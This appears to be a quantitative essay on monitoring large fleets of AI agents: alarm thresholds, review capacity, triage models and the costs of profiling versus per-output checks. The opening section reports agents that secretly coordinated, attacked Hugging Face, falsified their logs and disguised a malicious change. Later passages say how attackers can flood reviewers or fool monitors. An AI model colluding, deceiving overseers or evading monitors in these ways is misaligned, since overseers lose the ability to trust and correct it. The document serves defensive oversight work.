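METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed account of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used roughly $400,000 of model credits, or about $300 per transcript,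 though part of the money went on analysing the agents' messages.

The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed agents that had falsified their own logs by making one command appear as another. A later search found 96 such transcripts but still missed known cases.

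The analysts also tended to take the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as innocuous. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

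The investigators also still had a lot to read after delegating the analysis. The analysts wrote well over 1,000 pages, which were often hard to follow and did not put the most important findings first. The investigators ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts and had no time to read much of the analysis from several of them. A triage model that explains every alert at length could leave reviewers with the same problem.

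The analysts did better when a question had a definite answer. When asked to find who wrote each of 100 randomly chosen messages, they found the exact action for 93 and a probable author for six more. METR concluded that the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available, but believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

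Nearly all the transcripts in the investigation came from agents that had used the forbidden message board, so it can't show how well an AI reviewer would triage a typical fleet or how many harmless agents it would accuse. The investigation does give an operator reason to doubt an AI reviewer that clears an agent because the agent's explanation sounds sensible.

### When two checks make the same mistake

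The triage calculation assumed that the model wrongly passes on 5% of harmless agents, whatever the reason for the alert. That rate is plausible for alerts caused by chance, because those agents' logs contain nothing strange. It is less plausible for alerts caused by harmless changes, because an unfamiliar tool, for example, can both shift an agent's metrics and look suspicious to a model reading the log.

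Suppose again that 100 well-behaved agents a day are doing something new. If the triage model's errors were unrelated to the monitor's, it would pass on five of them. If the same novelty misled both, it might pass on 50. Together with the 26 chance alarms it passes on, those 50 would lower the precision of the list people see from 18% to 8%.

Shared mistakes also matter when the operator uses a second model to find what the first one missed. If each model misses 20% of the misbehaving agents and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. If the second model misses 80% of the cases that the first one missed, both will still miss 16%. Models with similar training are more likely to miss the same cases. In METR's investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol was both the analyst and the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. METR noticed no lies in its analysis but wasn't confident it would have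 detected them.

A behavioural profile has an advantage here because an agent can't use persuasive text to make its tool-call count look normal. A profile and a model that reads text should therefore make fairly different mistakes, if the log is accurate. About 7% of the transcripts in METR's set contained falsified commands. These were small tests, but an agent that falsified its log more thoroughly could mislead the profile, the triage model and the human reviewer at once.

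Sampling the alerts that the triage model dismissed is a poor way to measure how many real cases it misses. In the fleet, the model would dismiss about 501 agents a day, of which fewer than two are misbehaving, so a random sample of 50 would usually contain no misbehaving agents. The operator can learn more by planting 50 known cases of misbehaviour among the alerts. If the model and the reviewers together recognise 40 of them, their recognition rate is about 80%, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. This estimate applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour that the operator planted.

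## How should the alarm threshold be set for a whole fleet?

On an average day in the invented fleet, with no harmless changes, four different alarm limits give these results:

| Limit on z | Well-behaved agents flagged | Misbehaving agents flagged | Precision | Precision of alerts between this limit and the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,050 | 9.9 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 526 | 8.5 | 1.6% | 0.7% |
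| 4 | 13 | 5.0 | 28% | 23% |
| 5.16 (Bonferroni) | 0.05 | 1.2 | 96% | – |

The last column shows what the operator gains by loosening the limit. Lowering it from 4 to 3 adds 3.5 misbehaving agents and 513 well-behaved ones to the list, so fewer than one in 100 of the extra alerts is true.

The operator can choose a limit by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it would prevent, or by starting from how many reviews the staff can do in a day.

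### The cost rule

Reviewing an agent costs the same whether or not it is misbehaving, but prevents a loss only if it is. A review is therefore worthwhile when

probability that the agent is misbehaving > cost of the review / loss the review would prevent

If a review costs $50 and catching a misbehaving agent prevents a $5,000 loss, the operator should review any agent with more than a 1% chance of misbehaving.

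The rule applies to the marginal alert, the least suspicious one that still gets a review. At a limit of 3, the alerts between 3 and 4 fail the 1% test because they have only a 0.7% chance of being true, although the average for all alerts above 3 is 1.6%. Reviewing the alerts between 3 and 4 costs about $25,800 a day and prevents losses of about $17,400. The operator would be better off with a limit of 4, even though reviewing everything above 3 also saves more than it costs.

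The best limit lies between the two. If misbehaviour always raises one metric by 4 standard deviations, only high readings are suspicious, and the formula given earlier for the odds at each z-score leads to these limits:

| Loss prevented / cost of review | Review if the probability exceeds | Limit on z | Well-behaved agents reviewed per day | Misbehaving agents reviewed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
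| 2 | 50% | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10% | 3.9 | 9 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.3 | 87 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.7 | 580 | 9.0 |

In this rule, the loss is only the damage that a review would prevent. Suppose a leak would eventually cost $20,000, half of the damage has happened by the time the daily profile is ready, and reviewers recognise 70% of real cases. A review would then prevent $7,000 of damage on average. The figure is lower if the monitor would probably flag the agent again tomorrow, because today's review would then prevent only a day or two of damage.

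The rule also depends on prevalence, which operators rarely know. If misbehaviour were ten times rarer than the operator assumed, each limit in the table should be about 0.6 standard deviations higher. Even that small change in the limit has a large effect on the workload.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) studied a guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions need human approval, and counted allowing a catastrophic action as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The best policy under this weighting was to send almost everything to a person. This result depends heavily on the test set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, of which Turan had labelled 31 as too dangerous to allow and only 42 as safe. With a ratio of 50, an action needs a person's attention if it has more than a 2% chance of being catastrophic, and few actions in such a set could fall below that. In the invented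 fleet, where one agent in 1,000 misbehaves, the same ratio gives a limit of about 3.5.

### The capacity rule

Often the operator can't put a price on a loss but does know how many reviews the staff can do. Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best use of a fixed number of reviews is to take the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. In a fleet, these are the agents whose metrics are most probable under misbehaviour relative to normal behaviour. Flagging too many cases and reviewing a random subset is, in their words, "strictly worse". The effective number of detections is then

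misbehaving agents flagged × (reviews available / agents flagged)

Suppose the staff can review 50 agents a day. At a limit of 3, the monitor flags 534 agents, of which 8.5 on average are misbehaving, so a random 50 of them include about 8.5 × 50/534 ≈ 0.8 misbehaving agents. At a limit of 4, it flags 18 agents, and reviewing them all finds 5.0 misbehaving agents on average, about six times as many with about a third as many reviews.

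Most of the loss at a limit of 3 comes from reviewing flagged agents in random order. If reviewers instead start with the agent furthest from normal and work down, their 50 reviews reach about z = 3.7 and find 6.2 misbehaving agents. About 60% of the misbehaving agents score above 3.7, but only 8% of the original list's false alarms do. Ranking also finds more misbehaving agents than the limit of 4, which left 32 reviews unused.

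*Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that when the number of reviews is fixed, only the order of the scores affects which cases are selected. The scores therefore don't need to be accurate probabilities, and an operator who can't estimate prevalence can still follow the capacity rule. The cost rule can then show whether the capacity is sensible. In the fleet, the 50th agent on the list has about a 2% chance of misbehaving. If a review costs $50 and the preventable loss is $5,000, a review pays for itself when that chance is at least 1%, so further reviews would be worthwhile until the staff was doing about 100 a day.

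The budget should apply to the final list of agents, not to each detector separately. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, gives the example of seven detectors that each flag 10% of cases and together send 47% to review.

Standard training methods may also rank cases poorly at the top of the list, where all the reviews go. *A new perspective on classification* (2022) found that a model trained to account for the available capacity when ranking cases worked better than an ordinary classifier for deciding where to send fraud investigators. Fraiman and Fraiman found a similar result for credit card defaults.

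### When the largest departures are the wrong ones

Ranking by z works in the invented fleet because every metric follows the same bell curve. Suppose instead that one of the 20 metrics has the log-normal distribution described earlier, and misbehaviour affects only the others. About 43 of the 50 reviews would go to ordinary high values of that metric, and reviewers would find about 3.8 misbehaving agents instead of 6.2. The operator can avoid this by comparing each value with its own metric's history, for example by ranking values by how rarely a normal agent reaches them.

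Harmless changes are a bigger problem. If 100 well-behaved agents a day have a metric at around z = 10, they fill all 50 review places and the reviewers find almost no misbehaving agents. Choosing at random from all agents above a limit of 3 would find more of them, at 0.7 a day.

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo et al., 2024) describes a ranking system that deals with part of this problem. Google uses it to look for employees who abuse their access or whose accounts somebody has taken over. The system compares each action with the person's role, colleagues and past work, and discards unusual actions that several similar people took at about the same time. In a test, it ranked people each day by their last seven days of activity and left out anyone analysts had audited in that period. Without that exclusion, the same people stayed near the top of the list and the audits found fewer attackers.

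Suppose each harmless change in the fleet lasts a week. About 14 new ones then start each day, and once reviewers have cleared the backlog, excluding each cleared agent for seven days leaves 36 reviews for the other agents. Reviewers find almost six misbehaving agents in those 36 reviews. However, an attacker could hijack an agent the day after a reviewer cleared it, and the agent would stay off the list for most of a week.

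With ten audits a day at Google, which had over 100,000 employees, *Facade* found three or four of 15 simulated attackers, assuming analysts recognise every attacker they audit. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017) reported that 250 reviews a day caught 90% of the malicious activity in its test data. But those reviews covered 6.5% of the data, while *Facade*'s ten audits covered less than 0.01% of Google's workforce. The systems were also tested on different data, so the results don't show which is better. Kantchelian and colleagues caution that *Facade* relies on human features such as meetings and reporting lines, and doesn't apply to AI agents as it stands.

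An attacker who knows that review capacity is limited can try to exhaust it. In a simulation by Turan, reviewers made no mistakes in their first 25 reviews and then became steadily less reliable. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it in people. The attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. By 250, both policies had failed to the same degree. A fixed review list of 50 agents has a related weakness, since an attacker who can make 50 other agents behave strangely can push the important one off the list.

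### Stricter and looser limits for different agents

An agent that can make payments could do more harm than one that drafts meeting notes, so reviewing it prevents a larger loss. Suppose the prevented loss is 100 times the cost of a review for the 1,000 agents in the fleet that can make payments, and ten times for the other 9,000. The cost rule gives a limit of 3.3 for the payment agents and 3.9 for the others. Reviewers would then see about nine payment agents and 13 others a day.

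With a fixed number of reviews, the operator can rank agents by probability multiplied by preventable loss. An agent with a 5% chance of causing a $100,000 loss then comes before one with a 50% chance of causing a $5,000 loss. This again requires probabilities, and the main convenience of a simple ranking is that it doesn't need them. A cruder method is to reserve a share of the reviews for each risk group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions.

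The threshold should also depend on what happens after an alert, because a mistaken review wastes half an hour, while a mistaken shutdown stops useful work. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) uses separate thresholds for these two responses. It studies a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to detect calls that leak information. A threshold for sending single calls to review can flag 5% of harmless calls. Halting an agent needs a stricter threshold, set per episode, because one flagged call stops the whole episode. At that stricter threshold, the probe caught only 26% of the leaking episodes by the time of their first leak.

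AWS advises operators to contain an agent automatically when an anomaly exceeds a set severity. The system saves the agent's state for investigators, revokes its credentials and notifies any workflows that depend on it. In the invented fleet, a containment limit of 5.16 would stop a well-behaved agent by chance only once every 20 days. But if 100 agents a day had harmless changes at around z = 10, it would stop all 100. This is another reason to reserve automatic action for signatures of known threats, unless stopping an agent does very little harm.

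### When the fleet grows

If the operator keeps the same limit for every agent, the number of alerts grows in proportion to the fleet. If the operator keeps the same number of reviews, the limit has to rise and the detection rate falls. Here the prevalence stays at one in 1,000:

| Agents | Alerts per day at a limit of 4 | Detection rate at a limit of 4 | Limit that gives 50 alerts per day | Detection rate with 50 alerts |
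|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18 | 50% | 3.7 | 62% |
| 100,000 | 177 | 50% | 4.4 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,770 | 50% | 5.6 | 5% |

The largest fleet has 1,000 misbehaving agents, so 50 reviews can't catch more than 5% of them, however good the monitor is. Nearly every review finds one, so hiring more reviewers would help more than adjusting the limit. If the number of misbehaving agents stayed at ten while the fleet grew, the detection rate would fall more slowly, to 41% and then 24%, but most reviews would find no misbehaviour.

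The operator can also slow the agents down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* requires the operator to introduce delays, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the load exceeds what reviewers can handle. These measures limit the amount of unreviewed work, whereas a rising threshold lets it grow unnoticed.

Published detection rates are often measured at a false-alarm rate far too high for a big fleet. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors by how much misuse they catch while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless conversations. If 10% of agent-days raised a false alarm, the invented fleet would have about 1,000 false alarms a day.

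### Proving that false alarms are rare enough

A strict limit is useful only if its real false-positive rate is as low as the operator believes. Suppose the operator tests it on a number of independent, harmless cases and sees no alarm. If the true rate were as high as r, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − r) multiplied by itself once for each case. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses this to calculate the minimum number of cases. For 95% confidence it is

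cases needed = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

For a rate of one in 10,000, this gives about 30,000 cases. A single false alarm raises the figure to about 47,000.

A monitor whose true false-alarm rate is half the permitted rate will still usually fail this test, because it will raise an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30,000 cases and has only a 22% chance of raising none. To pass reliably, a monitor needs a true rate far below one in 10,000.

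The invented fleet produces 30,000 agent-days in three days, but a real fleet's agent-days aren't independent, because agents keep the same baselines and share servers. The share of agents flagged is a good estimate of the false-positive rate at a limit of 3. But at 5.16 most flagged agents are misbehaving and the share flagged is about 26 times the false-positive rate, so someone has to investigate every alert before the operator can count the false ones.

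A threshold set with enough data can still fail elsewhere, as Abbasi and colleagues found when they moved detectors between benchmarks. Gao tested probes that predict whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction. With 100 harmless calibration cases, one threshold should have kept the false alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence, but the rate on the test cases was 18.7%. Chance alone would produce that many false alarms less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases. Another version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. In a separate test with only 23 harmless calibration cases, Gao's procedure returned no threshold.

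### From 1.8 million prompts to 30 alerts

Salesforce has reported that a behavioural monitor on its Agentforce platform produces fewer than 30 alerts a day from about 1.8 million daily prompts sent by 55,000 organisations. These figures come from *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a summary based on the transcript of a March 2026 conference talk. Handelman (2026), in *[un]prompted 2026* lists the speakers as Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang, security data scientists at Salesforce.

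The monitor can't read the prompts, because they belong to customers. It uses measures such as how often an agent queries a database, what share of the data the agent reads and how rarely agents access the fields it read. It compares each session with the past behaviour of the user, the agent and the organisation. At the time of the talk, the monitor was a pilot that ran in batches, so alerts came 12 to 24 hours after the activity.

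One alert per 60,000 prompts is a misleadingly low rate, because the monitor profiles agents and sessions, not prompts. The platform has over 12,000 active agents a day, so 30 alerts is about one for every 400 agents. In the invented fleet, a limit of 4 raises 18 alerts from 10,000 agents, or one for every 570. That fleet produces 10 million outputs a day, more than 500,000 for each alert, yet its monitor still misses half of the misbehaving agents.

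The summary gives neither a detection rate nor a count of the attacks that the Salesforce monitor missed. Its precision was also uncertain, because the team was still scoring past alerts as correct or incorrect. The speakers advised tuning a detector to produce the desired number of alerts, which suggests that the low alert count was partly a choice. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026), the abstract of a later talk on a proof of concept, mentions "crucial data gaps" in monitoring, and changing the threshold cannot reveal activity that the logs leave out.

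Simulated attacks could provide some of the missing evidence. Salesforce planned to have a red team attack agents in a controlled environment before it let the monitor shut down customers' agents automatically.

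## When is profiling cheaper than checking every output?

Both methods have a computing cost and a human cost. For one day:

profiling = cost of computing the metrics + flagged agents × cost of reviewing an agent

per-output checking = outputs × price per check + flagged outputs × cost of reviewing an output

The invented fleet produces 10 million outputs a day, so checking every output is expensive even at a tiny price per check. Profiling is cheap to compute if the metrics are counts and averages taken from logs. Most of its cost is reviewers' time, so the total depends on the alarm limit.

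### Where the two costs are equal

At a limit of 3, the monitor flags 526 well-behaved agents a day. If a half-hour review of each one costs $30, rather than the $50 used in the earlier example, reviewing them all costs about $15,800 a day. At Li's prices, checking every output costs about $15,600 a day with a strong judge and $1,950 with a cheap one. Profiling therefore costs about the same as the strong judge and eight times as much as the cheap one, not counting the cost of reviewing outputs that the judge flags.

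If metrics cost nothing to compute and nobody reviews flagged outputs, the two methods break even when

share of agents flagged = outputs per agent × price per check / cost of reviewing an agent

Profiling costs the same as checking every output with the strong judge when 5.2% of agents are flagged a day (1,000 × $0.00156 / $30). For the cheap judge, the break-even share is 0.65%. In the invented fleet, those shares correspond to limits of about 3.0 and 3.6 standard deviations, and profiling is cheaper at any higher limit. Reviewing the flagged agents costs about $530 a day at a limit of 4, where 18 are flagged, and over $180,000 a day at a limit of 2, where more than 6,000 are.

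The formula doesn't include the number of agents, because the costs of profiling and of checking every output both grow in proportion to it. It does include the number of outputs per agent, so profiling has the greatest advantage when each agent produces many outputs.

The formula leaves out the cost of logging. Srikumar and Nguyen warn that a bank would find it impractical to keep and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call made by the agents that onboard its clients. An operator can count tool calls without storing any text, but a reviewer needs the text to judge a flagged agent. A reviewer judging a flagged output will usually need to see the earlier steps too, so most of the logging cost applies both to profiling and to checking every output.

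### False alarms on single outputs

Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, and reviewing each flag takes five minutes and costs $5. The fleet then has 10,000 false alarms a day, which cost $50,000 to review. This brings the daily cost of checking every output to $65,600 with the strong judge and about $52,000 with the cheap one. Profiling now breaks even against the strong judge when it flags 22% of agents, at a limit of about 2.5, and against the cheap judge when it flags 17%, at a limit of about 2.6.

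The judge's price now matters much less. Switching from the strong judge to the cheap one cuts the price per check by 88% but the total bill by only 21%. That saving disappears if the cheap judge's false-positive rate is even 0.03 percentage points higher.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% per output is also hard to achieve. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that uses a small language model to check each user message and each final response of a customer-facing agent. On their benchmark, the best version blocked 3.6% of the messages it should have allowed. The same rate would produce 360,000 false alarms a day in the invented fleet. The model did better on harmless queries to one of Uber's own agents, approving 99% to 100% of them, but even a false-positive rate of 0.5% would mean 50,000 false alarms a day.

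Uber's system blocks messages automatically, so it has no review costs of this kind. Its mistakes instead affect the users whose requests it refuses. If an agent is in the middle of a task, a wrongly blocked action might delay it by a few seconds or ruin an hour's work.

The next table starts from profiling at a limit of 3 and per-output checking with the cheap judge, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and $5 reviews. Each row changes one assumption:

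| Change | Profiling, per day | Per-output checking, per day | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16,000 | $52,000 | Profiling |
| Limit of 4 instead of 3 | $530 | $52,000 | Profiling |
| Baselines estimated from 14 days | $66,000 | $52,000 | Checking |
| 100 outputs per agent instead of 1,000 | $16,000 | $5,200 | Checking |
| False-positive rate of 0.01% per output | $16,000 | $7,000 | Checking |
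| Flagged outputs blocked without review | $16,000 | $1,950 | Checking |

The profiling figures include the few misbehaving agents that the monitor flags. Neither column includes the cost of wrongly blocked work or missed misbehaviour.

With a limit of 4, profiling would be the cheaper method in every row. If 100 well-behaved agents a day had large harmless changes, reviewing them would raise the cost of profiling to about $3,500 a day, and it would no longer be cheaper than a cheap judge that blocks outputs without review. If reviewing each agent took $300 of AI analysis, roughly what METR spent per transcript, profiling would cost $5,300 a day even without the harmless changes.

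### What a check really costs

Li's prices are for checks of about 630 tokens. That is enough for a short answer and a scoring prompt, but understanding an agent's action often requires seeing its earlier steps. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) gave its auditor the task and the agent's recent records, and used about 5,900 tokens per check on a public benchmark.

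At Li's average price per token, checks of that length would cost the fleet about $145,000 a day with the strong judge and $18,000 with the cheap one. These figures are probably too high, because 44% of the tokens came from a cache, and providers usually charge less for cached tokens. Still, longer checks shift the break-even point substantially in profiling's favour. At $18,000 a day, the cheap judge costs more than profiling at a limit of 3, even before anybody reviews the judge's alerts.

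The cost grows fastest when the checker reads the whole history again at every step. Pramod and colleagues express the price of monitoring one session as

cost = input price × tokens read at all checks + output price × samples per check × tokens written at all checks

The input cost of checking a session is proportional to its length if the checker reads each message once, and roughly proportional to the square of its length if the checker rereads the session so far at every new message. If an agent's 1,000 daily outputs come in 20 sessions of 50, and each message is equally long, the checker that rereads takes in 25.5 times as many tokens. If they come in a single session, it takes in about 500 times as many. Caching or checking less often reduces the difference in cost.

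A monitor's output costs more when it reasons in writing before giving its score. Pramod and colleagues note that such a monitor produces ten to a hundred times as much output. Averaging five such answers multiplies that cost by five.

A probe avoids most of this computation by using numbers that the agent's model has already computed. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) trained a probe for open models to predict whether the next action would exceed the agent's authority. The probe used about a hundred-millionth of the agent's computation and a billionth of that used by a model reading the agent's reasoning, so the reading model used about ten times as much computation as the agent.

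The probe and the reading model were about equally accurate once the agent had written its plan, with AUROCs of 0.941 and 0.944. But the probe also flagged between 7% and 14% of important actions that the agent was allowed to take. Reviewing these false alarms can be very expensive, even though running the probe costs almost nothing. Only an operator with access to the model's internal activity can use a probe, which excludes many companies that rent a model from a provider.

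### Falling overheads

Anthropic's classifiers against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons show how quickly the computing cost can fall. The first version increased computing costs by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its replacement adds about 1%, measured against the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. Other recent systems report their overhead in time. *ADTGuard* (2026) checks a model's answer after every generated token, and *StepGuard* (2026) checks every tool call:

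| System | What it checks | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers | Prompts and answers | 23.7% more computing cost |
| Anthropic's newer classifiers | Whole exchanges | About 1% more computing cost |
| *ADTGuard* | Every token | 12.4% more time per request |
| *StepGuard* | Every tool call | 7.2% of task time |
| Pal and colleagues | User messages and final responses | 95 milliseconds per check (median) |

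These figures aren't directly comparable, since a system can add little computation but still make an agent wait. StepGuard takes 600 milliseconds per call, so if every output in the fleet were a tool call, each agent would wait ten minutes a day. Profiling runs separately from the agents, so it doesn't delay them.

Suppose each agent in the fleet uses $10 of computing a day. Checking all its outputs costs $2.37 a day at the older overhead of 23.7% and $0.10 at the newer overhead of 1%. If each agent review costs $30 and no single outputs are reviewed, the break-even share of flagged agents falls from 7.9% to 0.33%, and the limit at which profiling becomes cheaper rises from about 2.9 to 3.8.

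False alarms on outputs also became rarer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran the newer system silently on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the original. In the invented fleet, 0.05% is 5,000 outputs a day. Having people review them at $5 each would cost $25,000 a day, still more than profiling costs at a limit of 3.

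The low rate comes from a classifier that looks only for weapons-related requests, and most requests to an AI model have nothing to do with weapons. Many ordinary actions by a coding agent look a little like misbehaviour, so an operator who wants one classifier to catch every kind of misbehaviour should expect more false alarms.

Faster checks can also be less accurate. Uber needed checks that took less than about 100 milliseconds. The fastest model that Pal and colleagues tried had a median time of 81 milliseconds, but it approved only 49% to 67% of harmless queries. They chose a 95-millisecond model that was far more accurate.

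### Equal cost does not mean equal protection

At a limit of 3, profiling the fleet costs about the same as checking its outputs with the strong judge, excluding the cost of reviewing the judge's alerts, but the two methods catch different things. In the earlier example, where an agent leaks a single customer record, a judge might have an 80% chance of recognising the leak. The profile's chance of an alert that day is about 5.3% at a limit of 3 and 0.13% at a limit of 4, the same as for an agent that leaks nothing.

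Checking every output can catch more of the ten misbehaving agents than profiling does. Suppose each agent produces five harmful outputs a day, and the judge has an 80% chance of catching each one. If the judge's mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one output from each of the ten agents on almost every day. Profiling at a limit of 4 catches five of the agents. With the cheap judge and $5 reviews, catching the extra five costs about $51,000 a day, or $10,000 per agent.

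That may be justified to stop a theft before it happens. It is hard to justify for misbehaviour that does its damage slowly, because the profile catches the agents responsible within two days on average. The judge also raises about 40 true alerts among 10,000 false ones, so only 0.4% of the alerts its reviewers receive are true, compared with 28% for the profile.

Timing can matter more than either rate. Pramod and colleagues mark a "harm window" in each session, which runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it completes the attacker's goal. The median window was two messages in attacks that hide an instruction in a tool's output, and ten in attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. An agent that produces 1,000 outputs a day at an even pace takes about three minutes to produce two and about 14 minutes to produce ten, so a daily profile would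 come much too late to stop either kind of attack.

Checking every output doesn't guarantee a timely alarm. All the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested were poor at placing their first flag inside the window when the attacker had split the goal into pieces. A checker that reads each output alone is the cheapest kind, but it can miss such an attack because every piece may look harmless by itself.

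Smaller checking models can lose accuracy on some attacks and not on others. On the split-up attacks, the monitors that read the whole history kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 even with a model of 2 billion parameters. On hidden instructions, the AUROC of a monitor told to judge the agent's current action fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion. An operator who uses a smaller model to save money therefore has to test it on each kind of attack that matters.

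A checker that sees only what the agent has seen cannot detect some violations. Fayyazi and colleagues built pairs of tasks that were identical except for one fact, such as a line of policy, that decided whether an action was allowed. They prove that no such checker can tell the two tasks apart until that fact appears in the agent's context. The remedy is to look up the permission before the agent acts, which adds to the cost of each check but may prevent the violation.

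### Metrics that need a judge

Profiling isn't cheap if computing a metric requires judging every output. The number of tool calls comes from the log, but a metric such as the share of misleading answers needs a model to read the answers. If the operator uses the strong judge on all 10 million outputs for one such metric, profiling costs $15,600 a day before any reviews, which is the expense it was meant to avoid.

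The operator can have the judge read a random sample instead. Sampling 5% of outputs cuts the cost to $780 a day but leaves only 50 judged outputs per agent per day, which is plenty for measuring common behaviours but far too few for rare ones.

Suppose an agent's share of bad outputs doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. In 17,500 outputs, the normal number of bad ones is 17.5, with a standard deviation of about 4.2, so a limit of 3 standard deviations is about 30. After the rise, the expected number is 35, with a standard deviation of about 5.9. The count then has roughly an 80% chance of exceeding 30. Larger rises take far fewer outputs to detect:

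| Bad outputs rise from 0.1% to | Outputs needed for an 80% chance | Time if all are judged | Time if 5% are judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 17,500 | 18 days | 350 days |
| 0.5% | 1,600 | 1.6 days | 32 days |
| 1% | 430 | 10 hours | 9 days |

The figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, the flagged share rises from 0.2% to 0.3% instead of from 0.1% to 0.2%. The rise is the same size but harder to detect, because the flagged share varies more by chance. Detecting it takes about 32,000 judged outputs, which means 32 days if every output is judged and nearly two years if only 5% are.

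Sampling works much better for a problem that affects the whole fleet. A 5% sample contains 500,000 outputs a day, so if a bad update doubled every agent's share of bad outputs, it would take about 50 minutes to collect the necessary 17,500 judged outputs. If a single output contains a leak, the sample has only a 5% chance of including it.

Network engineers accepted a similar loss when there was too much traffic to record in full. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of NetFlow, a protocol for recording network traffic, which an operator might set to log one packet in every 1,000. They also recommend that companies monitor high-stakes agents more heavily than others. In the invented fleet, using the strong judge to check every output of the 1,000 agents that can make payments and 5% of the others' outputs would cost about $2,300 a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would add $7,250 in reviews.

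The operator can also vary the sampling rate over time. In one of Li's configurations, the strong judge normally scores few items, and its sampling rate rises as evidence of a decline accumulates:

sampling rate = minimum + (1 − minimum) × (current evidence / alarm limit)

If the strong judge always scores at least 2% of items, it scores 51% when the evidence is halfway to the limit. Varying the share this way cost less than a fixed sample but took longer to detect a decline. For the smallest declines, it did no better than a fixed sample of similar cost.

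Li based the sampling rate on the strong judge's accumulated evidence because the cheap judge didn't detect the declines. Two rules that relied on the cheap judge's scores failed. One sent so many items to the strong judge that it cost nearly as much as full checking, and the other never increased sampling. A cheap check can save money only if it detects something unusual about the cases that need a closer look.

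### A cheap screen before a close check

Many systems now combine the methods. A cheap screen covers everything, and a slower check examines whatever the screen picks out. The daily cost becomes

combined cost = cost of the screen + cases passed on × price of a close check + cases flagged × cost of review

As with human review, misbehaviour goes undetected if either step misses it.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this two-step design to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a first step that needed little compute rejected nearly all the empty regions. It also cites recent work in which a probe screened a model's traffic before passing some of it to a classifier that needed more compute. Together they kept most of the classifier's accuracy and used little more compute than the probe alone.

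A behavioural profile can be the screen. At a limit of 3, it selects 534 agents a day for further checking, with 534,000 outputs between them. Checking those outputs with the strong judge costs $830. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of them, reviewing the flags adds $2,700. The total is about $3,500, compared with $16,000 for having people review all 534 agents.

Some of the savings could pay for a looser limit. At a limit of 2.5, the profile flags about 2,200 agents, and the judge and reviews together cost about $14,600. This is still cheaper than human review at a limit of 3, and it raises the share of misbehaving agents that get a close look from 85% to 95%.

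However, a judge that reads outputs one at a time can dismiss a pattern the profile detected, such as a surge of queries that each look normal. To avoid this, the judge has to see the reason for the alert and the agent's recent history, which makes each check longer. If each check cost ten times as much, the strong judge's share of the bill at a limit of 3 would be about $8,300.

The screen can also be the main expense, because it runs on every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues first tried a small classifier that passed about 10% of exchanges to a larger one that was three times as expensive. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange it examines, the screen cost 1/3 of a unit per exchange and the close check averaged 0.1, so the screen accounted for 77% of the total. Replacing the small classifier with a probe made the system about eight times cheaper, though the larger classifier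 still had to examine the 5.5% of traffic that the probe passed on.

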